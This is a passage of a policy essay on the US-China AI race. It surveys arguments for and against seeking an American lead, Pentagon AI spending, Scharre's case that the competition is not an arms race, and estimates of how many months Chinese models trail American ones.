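This plan has a dangerous middle stage, because China would see the lead growing before it became unbeatable. Aschenbrenner accepts in a footnote that governments would have a big incentive to disable an enemy's computing clusters before the enemy gained a permanent lead. He wants to make the offer partly to prevent such an attack, but he would make it only once the outcome was clear, and a rival that meant to attack would do so before then.

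In his account, American progress also does much to prompt China to race. He wrote in 2024 that the Chinese leadership had not yet recognized the importance of AGI. He expected it to do so as AI began to automate software engineering, AI companies' revenue soared and Americans built trillion-dollar computing clusters. American progress would then alarm China much as Sputnik alarmed the United States. His argument holds even if China would have recognized AGI's importance anyway, perhaps because of its own engineers' progress, but the speed of American work would still affect when it did.

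### A coalition with a stick and a carrot

Dario Amodei also wants democracies to gain superiority first and bargain afterwards. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he proposes an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies secures its own supply of chips, expands its AI quickly, and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. The coalition then uses AI for military superiority, which he calls the stick, and offers a carrot, a share in the benefits of AI, to any country that supports its strategy to promote democracy. He compares this to Atoms for Peace, the programme under which Eisenhower offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, and would eventually be better off if they gave up competing and took the same bargain.

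Amodei called this his current guess at the best approach, and he returned to it in June 2026 in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. By then he thought a nation three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. In the newer version, members would jointly produce enough drones and cyberdefences to defend one another. Membership would also be more open, with "less naturally aligned" countries able to join if they met the coalition's standards. Each country would keep authority over its own affairs, and ideally every country would join.

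The case for a strong lead depends on what the rivals want. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* argues against Amodei that autocracy concerns how a government treats its own people, and that the United States should ask whether China is aggressive abroad. Believers in deterrence can point to Taiwan, but a government that wants Taiwan may not want much else. Aschenbrenner, who lists the Communist Party's crimes at length, writes that he does not know its intentions. Amodei also has a commercial interest in the export controls he recommends, since Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies they hold back.

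### The uncertain years before AGI

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, shares the worry about a confusing race but has a different remedy. In her chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), she argues that the main danger comes before AGI arrives, when governments know something important is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. If AGI came sooner, she argues, governments would have less time to make a fatal mistake, and once it arrived, it might help them foresee how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade.

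Kreps argues for speed with openness, which is different from arguing for a wide American lead. She assumes governments can follow one another's progress through published test results and the amount of computing power in use. Aschenbrenner wants American AI companies to lock down their research, because he thinks Chinese spies could otherwise steal the key methods and wipe out the lead. That secrecy would protect the lead but leave Beijing guessing about its size, and Kreps thinks such guessing leads states to miscalculate.

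She also assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection, predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If his prediction is closer to correct, the uncertain period will be short whether or not anyone hurries.

Brundage thinks speed is itself dangerous. Companies had sometimes held new models back for many months, but two years later they typically gave outside testers a few days or weeks. They were mostly racing each other. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's argument, because a two-year lead over China doesn't give an American company extra time if another American company is two months behind it. The lead would improve safety only if the government, or the companies themselves, made all of them slow down together.

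### Better models, fewer drones

Charles Ferguson, a technology investor and film-maker, agrees that the rivals will arm whatever the United States does. In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026), he predicts that neither Washington nor Beijing will accept limits on AGI. But he questions whether the United States has the right kind of lead. Nuclear weapons aside, he thinks military power will depend on AI, the capacity to manufacture drones, data from real combat to train the AI, and institutions that can use all three.

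By this standard, the country with the best models could still have the weaker army. Ferguson expects Chinese manufacturers to make between 8 and 15 million drones in 2026, and Ukraine to make 10 million. The Pentagon's December 2025 plan aimed for 300,000 by 2027. China's main weakness is combat data, because it has not fought a war since 1979. Ferguson thinks Russia is in the worst position of any major power, so far behind in chips, data centres and models that the war in Ukraine may leave it with little but natural resources and nuclear weapons.

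If Ferguson is right, the American lead is weakest in the capabilities that would restrain an army. To fix that, the United States would have to buy millions of drones, which Beijing would see as a threat much more readily than commercial software. A lead strong enough to deter China would therefore also be more likely to alarm it. Ferguson, whose investments include Nvidia, Microsoft and many AI start-ups, doesn't discuss this drawback.

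He expects no treaty because governments can hide or falsify software and training data, and inspections would give foreign spies a way in. This supports the claim that agreements cannot replace a lead. It also weakens the hope of a later settlement, because even if the United States negotiated from strength, it would still need to check that China was keeping the deal.

### What Washington has adopted

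American officials have adopted the part of this view that concerns getting ahead. In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission used a chapter of its annual report, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), to call for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. It wanted Congress to fund "racing to and acquiring" AGI, which it defined as systems that match or exceed people in all kinds of thinking. This was its top recommendation, according to The Washington Times (2024).

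The commission can only advise, but it has continued to address AI. A year later it argued that whoever led in quantum computing and AI would control the encryption of the digital economy, as Breaking Defense reported in *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). Its November 2026 report made 30 recommendations, and Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) identifies AI, chips and data security as its main subjects.

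The Pentagon's position matters more because it comes with orders. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, signed the Department of War's AI strategy memorandum (2026), which directs the armed forces to "accelerate America's Military AI Dominance". He wants them to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. Seven leading projects include Swarm Forge, which is to find new ways of fighting with and against AI, and Open Arsenal, which is meant to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".

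The words "AI arms race" appear once in the memorandum, in a paragraph about designing systems with parts that the armed forces can replace quickly. Elsewhere in it, Hegseth writes that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future. He names neither China nor Russia, though the memorandum has classified annexes. In a speech on 12 January he was blunter about who had started the race. Asianet Newsable's *US to become 'AI-first' warfighting force to ensure military lead* quotes him as saying that the United States had been running "a peacetime science fair" while its adversaries ran "a wartime arms race". A Chinese official could likewise quote the memorandum to justify a Chinese programme, as the spiral model would predict.

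Hegseth's priorities differ from Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's. Aschenbrenner wants a lead so that the United States can slow down and make AI safe. Hegseth tells the armed forces to treat moving too slowly as a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment", where alignment means getting AI to do what people intend. He also offers rivals nothing in return for restraint, but a military order would not normally include a diplomatic offer, so the omission is weak evidence about the rest of the government's position. He comes closest to a theory of how rivals will respond in Project Grant, which is supposed to replace "static postures" in deterrence with "dynamic pressure with interpretable results". That suggests pressing a rival and watching what it does, but he doesn't explain further.

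Amodei writes that his plan would also need AI companies and democratic governments to work closely together. However, Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations recounts in *The AI Balance of Power* that the Pentagon fell out with Amodei's own company, Anthropic, over surveillance and autonomous weapons, and labelled it a supply-chain risk while the armed forces were using its Claude model in operations in Iran. An American promise to share the benefits of AI would depend on companies that the government does not fully control.

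### An offer or an ultimatum

The main objection to gaining superiority first and making an offer afterwards is that the offer would look like an ultimatum. China would have to give up competing before it received most of the benefits, and would then have no way to enforce the bargain.

Suppose the deal is worth 10 to China if the United States keeps its promise and nothing if it doesn't, while refusing is worth 4. China should accept if it thinks the promise is more than 40 per cent likely to hold. A wider lead might reduce the value of refusing to 1, which would lower that threshold to 10 per cent. Aschenbrenner and Amodei count on this effect. But a wider lead also gives the United States less reason to keep its promise, so China may become less confident that it will.

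The terms of the offer matter too. Aschenbrenner would promise to stay out of China's internal affairs, but Amodei's coalition exists partly to promote democracy, and its members would have to reject AI-powered repression. He also hopes that democracies will use better AI to "win the information war" and reach people through channels that autocrats cannot block. One commentary on his proposal is titled *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China*. Communist Party leaders who read it that way would fear the offered benefits as well as the threats, and even a perfectly reliable promise would not persuade them.

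The physicist Max Tegmark argues in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that an entente would virtually guarantee a Chinese race for AGI, with both sides cutting corners on safety. He calls it a "suicide race" because people are closer to building AGI than to controlling it, and both countries would lose if either built it. Aschenbrenner also fears a close race, but would answer that a Chinese effort is coming anyway and that only a large lead leaves time to deal with the danger.

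He cites the nuclear non-proliferation system as evidence that an offer from strength can work. Under it, countries gave up the bomb in exchange for help with peaceful nuclear technology, and American military power backed the arrangement. Most of the world accepted those terms, but America's main rivals kept their weapons. The Soviet Union did so even though it helped write the 1968 treaty, and China, which had tested a bomb in 1964, joined only in 1992, as a recognised nuclear power.

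The Cuban missile crisis is a closer precedent for a bargain with a main rival. Kennedy had a large nuclear advantage in October 1962, but he still had to promise not to invade Cuba and secretly agree to remove American missiles from Turkey. The Soviet Union could confirm for itself that those missiles were gone.

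## The view that the competition is not an arms race

The first two views both treat AI as something that countries arm themselves with, though they disagree about whether an American lead frightens rivals or restrains them. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, thinks this is largely a mistake. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he accepts that armed forces are competing to use AI and that this is risky, but argues that it isn't an arms race.

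If he is right, Russia and China could react strongly to an American lead without buying unusual numbers of weapons. They might put AI into factories, offices and military headquarters instead.

### Scharre's test

Scharre takes his definition of an arms race from a 1979 article by Michael Wallace. It requires at least two countries of roughly comparable strength whose foreign and defence policies depend heavily on each other. Their rivalry must also cause their military spending to rise abnormally fast at the same time. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, whereas growth in an arms race is above 10 per cent and can reach 20 or 25.

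Scharre thinks the United States and China are arguably comparable and interdependent in this way, but that spending on AI does not meet the test. Bloomberg Government estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7 per cent of its budget. In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at roughly 1 per cent.

A small share does not directly answer Wallace's question, since a small item can grow very fast, but it does limit how much AI can have added to the total. If AI spending is 1 per cent of a budget and doubles in a year, it adds only 1 per cent to the whole budget.

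Scharre also argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to the internal combustion engine than to a tank, and that its civilian uses may matter more in the long run. He compares AI to the industrial revolution. Between 1830 and 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, but rose by only 7 per cent in Russia.

The comparison is less reassuring than it looks, because a Chinese leader who knows the history has good reason to fear a rival's lead in a civilian technology. By Scharre's figures, China's share of world manufacturing fell from about a third in 1790 to 6 per cent in 1900, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 per cent of the world's land. But the obvious remedy for falling behind would be to catch up in industry. China would need extra weapons only if it expected trouble before it caught up.

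### The 2027 budget

The Pentagon's latest request is much larger than the sums Scharre had in mind. The Pentagon is asking for $1.45 trillion for the financial year that began in October 2026. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists $46 billion of this for "sovereign AI infrastructure", which includes government-owned computing centres and containers of computing equipment for use in the field. Another $53.6 billion is for drones and defences against them. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, puts the request for AI and joint command and control at $58.5 billion, including the $46 billion.

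The share depends on what one counts and on what Congress agrees to pay for.

| What is counted | Amount | Share of the Pentagon's budget |
|---|---|---|
| AI research and development, 2020 | $5 billion | 0.7% |
| AI and joint command and control, 2027 request | $58.5 billion | 4.0% |
| The same, plus drones and counter-drone defences | $112.1 billion | 7.7% |
| AI and joint command and control, if Congress rejects the separate $350 billion package | up to $12.5 billion | up to 1.1% |

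None of these is a precise measure of military AI. Command systems include much besides AI, many drones need a human pilot, and the $46 billion is for a project lasting several years.

The last row matters because the AI infrastructure and nearly all the new drone money are in a $350 billion package that Donald Trump wants Congress to pass separately from the ordinary budget. *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package* (Rainey, 2026) describes the full request as a long shot. A week later Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said the package was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026).

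The Senate's draft keeps nearly $69 billion of the package by moving it into the ordinary budget. Munitions, missile defence and F-35 fighters appear to take about $56 billion of that in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, leaving too little for the full $46 billion of AI infrastructure. Drones and counter-drone defences get $6.2 billion. The Pentagon had wanted $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Working Group alone, up from $225.9 million a year earlier, an increase that Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) puts at 24,070 per cent.

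So Scharre's 1 per cent figure is out of date for the funding the Pentagon wants, but may still be about right for the funding it receives.

The evidence from the growth of the whole budget is similarly mixed. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) calculates that the full request, rounded to $1.5 trillion, is 42 per cent larger than the previous year's budget, an increase far above Wallace's threshold. These figures imply that the previous budget was about $1.06 trillion, so a final figure of $1.1 trillion would be an increase of only about 4 per cent before inflation. Beinart's *Coons* (2026) reports that Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending panel, expects a total closer to $1 trillion. The ordinary budget alone would grow faster, because part of the 2026 total was one-time money. The Senate Appropriations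 Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* describes its version as the largest ever after inflation, but it comes to 3.22 per cent of the American economy, well below the Cold War average.

Wallace's condition about causes also raises a difficulty, because much of the budget increase would probably have happened even if China had no AI industry. The Senate committee names China and Russia among the threats, but it also names Iran and North Korea and worries about low stocks of munitions. Rogers wanted at least enough money to cover the shortfall that Venezuela and Iran had created in the budget.

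The sum can't be calculated for China because Beijing doesn't publish a figure for military AI. An arms race needs at least two countries, and the American numbers cover only what the leader is buying. The claim about a reverse Sputnik concerns what its rivals would buy in response.

### Who learns to use it

Scharre describes the contest between the United States and China as an "adoption competition". He thinks that having a technology first, or having the best version, usually matters less than working out how to use it. For example, an army with tanks still has to decide how to use them, and its cavalry may be unwilling to cooperate.

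Money does not solve this quickly. Almost a year after Congress passed an earlier one-time defence package, the Pentagon had committed only half of it, according to the Senate committee. If the American armed forces are that slow to place orders, a rival has some time after a new model's release before it changes the balance of power.

On this view, the release of a better American model should not alarm Beijing much, but an impressive use of AI in a war might. Scharre points out that Ukraine spent a few tens of millions of dollars on explosive drone boats that sank or damaged Russian warships worth hundreds of millions. An American success on that scale would be as hard to dismiss as Sputnik was, and other armed forces would probably want the same weapons or a defence against them. The adoption argument is therefore more about when an arms race might start than whether one could.

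### Different goals in China

Chinese companies may also be aiming at something other than the most capable model. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, from the Washington think tank, argues that Chinese developers are "racing along other axes of progress", and gives two reasons: constraints on the industry and Beijing's policy priorities. Ryan Hass, Kyle Chan and R. David Edelman likewise discuss two countries with different AI strategies in a podcast, Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?*

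If Chinese companies have turned to other goals mainly because they lack chips, they will probably try to build the most capable models once they have enough. If they are following Beijing's priorities, they may keep pursuing those goals even with enough chips, and an American lead in the most capable models would bother their government less.

Other goals may still be military. A small, cheap model that runs on a factory robot may also suit a drone. The "good-enough AI" that *Before parity* expects the Chinese military to use could make its forces formidable even without a world-leading model.

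*AI and Arms Races*, from CEPA, another Washington think tank, argues that the leading firms want profits and are not building weapons, so revenue and market share are the most reliable measures of their success. This is true of what the firms set out to make, but it applies less to how governments use their products, as the American use of Claude in Iran shows. The Chinese military has no reason to ignore a capability just because a company built it for profit.

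### Race talk as an argument against regulation

Critics who consider "arms race" a poor description say the phrase is popular because it is useful. In a 2019 debate, the presidential candidate Andrew Yang warned that the United States might be losing an AI arms race to China (Foreign Policy, 2019). By 2025 the phrase was being used in arguments about domestic law. According to Lawfare, Senator Ted Cruz said when announcing a hearing that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" rather than to burden AI developers.

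Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the argument that a country must give up safety rules because they would slow it down and let its rival win. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation after supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI arms race. The ban did not become law.

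Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, finds three assumptions in the argument and disputes each of them:

- **Speed produces a lasting lead.** The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months, by figures available in 2025.
- **Rules seriously slow innovation.** Abiri replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty, and that unclear liability can paralyse a company.
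- **Going faster makes the country safer.** Abiri expects weaker rules to help propagandists first, then people who want biological weapons, and in the end to leave governments with AI that nobody can control.

When both countries reason this way, each cites the other as grounds for dropping its own safeguards. Abiri thinks the arms race story survives because it benefits the people who tell it, letting companies escape oversight and giving politicians a simple message. In support, Abiri cites *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a 2025 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who is sceptical that China is racing for dominance.

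This is a good reason to be suspicious of lobbyists, but their claim could be true even if it serves their interests. Abiri also sets aside whether the arms race metaphor is apt, and asks only whether deregulation would help a country in such a race. The paper is therefore better evidence about how people use talk of a race than about whether a race exists.

Its argument about lasting leads has a consequence that Abiri doesn't pursue. If an American advantage disappears within months, Beijing has less to fear from it and less reason to buy weapons that take years to build.

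### What spending figures miss

A military rivalry can be serious without showing up in the total budget. Scharre gives the example of poison gas in the First World War, which Germany developed partly because it feared French work on gas. Both armies suffered more, and neither gained much. A test that looks for 10 per cent growth in military spending would miss that rivalry.

Private investors pay for most AI development, which makes it harder to judge from defence budgets whether there is an arms race. Scharre argues that including private investment would weaken the case for calling the competition an arms race, since most of that money does not go into weapons. This is a fair point about spending, but if the armed forces can adapt a commercial model in a few weeks, investors have paid for part of a military capability that no defence budget records.

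Scharre himself warns of an arms race in speed. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, asked what the United States would do if its competitors let machines make decisions faster than people can, even if the decisions were bad. Each side might automate more to keep up with the other, until commanders could no longer stop a battle from escalating. Stock exchanges can halt trading when algorithms cause a sudden crash, but no comparable body can halt a war. Scharre compares this competition to an arms race in biology, in which predator and prey keep adapting to each other and neither gains.

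Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) write in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that "arms race dynamics are already observable" in military AI. They expect smaller wars to speed up the competition, because armies can test AI in them and share what they learn, and they describe a network through which China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange such knowledge. This is evidence of an arms race in some military uses of AI, though the civilian competition is much larger. The paper is weaker evidence for a reverse Sputnik, in which an American lead pushes Russia and China into a race, because armies would copy what works on the battlefield whichever country had the best models.

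A mistaken belief in an arms race can also do some of the damage of a real one. Scharre worries most that armed forces which think they are racing will cut back on testing. His example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. A funding deadline caused that pressure, and fear of China could easily cause more.

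The missile gap shows that such a belief can also change what a government buys. If American politicians keep announcing an arms race, officials in Beijing and Moscow may believe them and order weapons. An arms race could then follow even if Scharre was right in 2021 that the competition was not one.

### What would refute the view

This view would be hard to defend if American and Chinese military spending both grew by more than 10 per cent a year after inflation for several years, and if evidence from both governments linked each country's increases to the other's military AI. A single large American budget would not be enough evidence against it, especially if Congress cut that budget.

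Spending totals could also stay flat while the weapons changed. *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails* (Freedberg, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, would consider giving up some expensive traditional weapons to pay for cheap autonomous ones. If China made the same trade, both countries could fill their arsenals with autonomous weapons without spending more, and by Scharre's test there would still be no arms race. Deliveries would then be better evidence than budgets. If each country ordered more autonomous weapons soon after the other deployed its own, and slowed its orders when the other slowed, that would point to an arms race in military AI.

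The stronger claim about a reverse Sputnik would also require the Chinese or Russian orders to follow American advances in AI more closely than they followed events in Ukraine or the Taiwan Strait.

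## How large the American lead is and what rivals can see of it

The size of the American lead in AI depends on what one measures. As of December 2026, the best American models on public sale are probably four to nine months ahead of the best Chinese ones. American companies also keep stronger models to themselves, and the leading companies have roughly ten times the computing power of their Chinese competitors. There is no public measure of the lead in military use.

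### Public models

*As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reports that some experts put the American lead at three years or more when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. The lead soon shrank. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests of AI models into a single index. On that index, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

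An American lead given in months is usually the time since American models first performed as well as the best Chinese model does now. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had examined. The model performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

CAISI treats models like students sitting an exam. Each model has an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and the chance of a correct answer is

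p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has an even chance of solving a task when its ability, θ, equals the task's difficulty, δ, and the chance approaches certainty as ability exceeds difficulty by a wider margin. CAISI chooses the values of θ and δ that best fit the results. On its scale, GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260 and DeepSeek's model scored 800. GPT-5.5 should therefore have about a 93 per cent chance of solving a task that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving.

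The tests that DeepSeek chose to publish implied a lag of only two months. CAISI's estimate is more trustworthy because CAISI chose its tests in advance and included unpublished ones that developers could not have trained their models on.

### Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. The evaluator Arena ranked it above Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). K3 also ranked above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in Arena's broader text ranking, and it cost 40 per cent less. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said that America's commanding lead was gone.

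A week later, the British and American government testers UK AISI and CAISI published their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs the Chrome browser. The best American models turned an average of 20 of them into attacks that could take over the target, while Kimi K3 managed none. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer might not get the same results from them.

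*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026), attributes much of the disagreement to the choice of tests. Moonshot published 35 results, 24 of them for vision or agent tasks. None concerned hacking, and few involved serious mathematics. Kimi K3 was less than two months behind on Artificial Analysis's popular index, which leans towards agent tasks and short coding problems. It was about five months behind on an early calculation of its place on Epoch's index, which adjusts for the difficulty of each test. The second figure is the better guide for a military planner, though it rested on a handful of results.

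The British institute had already found that the gap in hacking ability was narrowing. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

By December the gap may have been growing again. Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 in November, and on 27 November Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the output of a better one).

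| Source | Chinese side of the comparison | Months behind | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | Best models | 7 on average | Index of many tests |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 | 16 tests in five fields |
| Clark, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 | 70 British government tests of hacking skills |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 4.4–5.3 | Early estimate on Epoch's index |
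| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 1.2–1.6 | Artificial Analysis index |
| Ahmed, November 2026 | Models in general | Up to 9 | Forecast |

Newspapers often give the gap as a percentage instead, which makes it look smaller. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 per cent in October, the lowest on record. But Business Today (2026) reported a Stanford figure of 2.7 per cent for March, and *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence for 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June. These figures come from different measures, so they do not form a trend.

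The percentage gap between models also shrinks when a test is too easy. In CAISI's results, GPT-5.5 scored 99 per cent on one mathematics contest and DeepSeek's model scored 96. On an unpublished software test, the scores were 78 and 44. A reader in Beijing could therefore put the gap at 3 percentage points or at eight months, and neither figure would be false.

### Models that companies keep back

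Anthropic's staff could use Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public heard of it. On 7 April the company announced that it would not release the model generally because of its hacking ability. Mythos had found thousands of software flaws that the developers did not know about, and 99 per cent of them were still open to attack. Anthropic let a few dozen organisations, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, use the model to fix flaws through a programme called Project Glasswing.

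In *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, Goldstein calls the model potentially the most destructive cyberweapon in history and expects efforts to contain the technology to fail. Epoch AI's June 2026 review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, is less alarming. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

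In June Anthropic launched Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards, for general use. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* recounts that the Commerce Department put export controls on Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 that month, and Anthropic shut off access for everyone. This left a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, as the best available for web development by Arena's ranking, although what each country could build had not changed. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 five months after the suspension.

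Including Mythos makes the lead look considerably larger. Extrapolating from recent progress, scaling01 projects that the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai will match Mythos in the last days of December 2026, nearly nine months after its announcement. The trend for Chinese models as a whole points to March 2027, 11 months after the announcement. Both projections assume that the pace of progress stays the same.

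Withholding a model may also slow competitors by preventing them from distilling it. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) distinguishes what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, talent and data from what they get from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation. The Decoder reports that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. If distillation matters as much as he suggests, a company that withholds its best model both widens the lead and hides it.

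### Computing power and military use

Computing power is easier for a rival to follow, because companies announce their spending and data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. Distillation and clever engineering probably make up for only part of a tenfold gap.

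Investment plans suggest a similar ratio. Chan told a congressional committee in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026) that Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while the four biggest American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. That averages about $163 billion for each American company in one year, compared with about $18 billion a year for Alibaba. China is trying to catch up in chips. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its latest AI chips in 2026 and Cambricon 500,000, though both companies' chips are well behind Nvidia's best. In April, Epoch AI therefore thought the gap in models was unlikely to narrow much for two or three years, and Ahmed's forecast in November fits that.

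Military use has no comparable index. Chan says only that Chinese military and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack and defence. China makes far more drones than the United States, but the American armed forces have more recent experience of using the newest models in war, including Claude in Iran. Combining these advantages into a single measure of the lead would require knowing how much each matters in a war that has not happened.

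None of the estimates in months cover Russia, which Charles Ferguson describes as far behind both the United States and China. But Russia can download Chinese open-weight models. With enough chips to run them, a Russian ministry could be only a few months further behind the American frontier than a Chinese ministry, even if no Russian company trains a competitive model.

### What rivals cannot see

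A foreign government could not test Mythos Preview in April, so it had to rely on Anthropic's description and whatever its spies could add. It also could not know how many other models of that quality existed. In July, scaling01 presumed that OpenAI and Anthropic had finished training models they had not yet released.

Rivals can learn from an outside evaluation that an American company's AI progress has accelerated without learning how. In November 2026 the evaluator METR estimated, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2024 and most of 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it might help other developers.

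Neither the United States nor China knows exactly how capable the other's AI models are. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that China may well have excellent models that it keeps private. If so, Chinese leaders may know that the lead is smaller than American estimates suggest.

Governments also hide what their armed forces do with AI. The Pentagon's AI strategy has classified annexes, and a military agency can adapt a commercial model without telling anyone. Even an agency's own staff may find it hard to say how much a better model helps. The British and American network test is closer to a military task than most tests are, since a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. But the simulated network has no defenders, does not penalise the attacker for setting off alarms, and contains a route that its designers built in. A model that completes the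 test might fail against a guarded power station, or might succeed with help from skilled people.

### How uncertainty changes the threat

When preparing too little for a rival's lead would do more harm than preparing too much, planners who are less sure of the lead's size have reason to prepare for a larger one, even if their best guess is the same. Suppose their best guess is seven months, and they believe that each month of lead they fail to prepare for would do four times as much harm as a month of needless preparation. Their best plan is to prepare for a lead large enough that they see only a 20 per cent chance of the actual lead being larger. If they think any lead from five to nine months is equally likely, they prepare for 8.2 months. If they think any lead from one to 13 months is equally likely, they prepare for 10.6 months.

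Boasts have the same effect. Donald Trump told Axios that "we're beating China by a lot". He was probably speaking to Americans, but foreign planners hear him too. They may discount the claim as politics but still wonder whether he has seen something they haven't.

Some of the people who describe the danger also profit from it. Anthropic's announcement that Mythos was too dangerous to release was both a warning and a striking advertisement for the model. The experts Goldstein quotes include the head of Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against hackers, and a partner at a cybersecurity investment firm whose advisory board Goldstein sits on. They may all be right, but a foreign analyst who reads only such sources will form a high estimate of the danger and find it hard to tell how much to discount it.

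Uncertainty can also make a threat seem smaller. If the planners in the example are short of money, needless preparation may hurt them more than being unprepared. If the relative harm of these two mistakes is reversed, they would prepare for a lead of 5.8 months when the range is narrow and only 3.4 months when it is wide. A government at war, with little to spare, might reason this way about a danger it cannot measure.

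Confusing evidence also makes it harder to persuade a finance ministry to provide money. Within one summer, an official could have read that the United States was far ahead, that it had lost its lead, and that Chinese models were still months behind. After the release of Kimi K3, the analyst Ryan Fedasiuk told Chow, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on". American companies that want lighter regulation have a reason to say that China is right behind them, and Chinese state media have a reason to agree. An official who already doubts that the American lead is a threat can quote either source to argue that the lead is small.

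The two effects may apply to different events. An announcement like the one about Mythos includes a frightening claim that outsiders cannot check, so it is more likely to set off worst-case planning than a steady run of slightly better public models is.

### Racing a German bomb

During the Second World War, the United States kept racing Germany to build an atomic bomb after Germany had dropped out. German scientists had been the first to split the nucleus of a heavy atom, and Adolf Hitler's ambitions were plain. The physicist Leo Szilárd had conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for six years. In August 1939, he and Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to act. *Are you really in a race?* recounts that scientists joined the American project because they feared a German monopoly, even a brief one.

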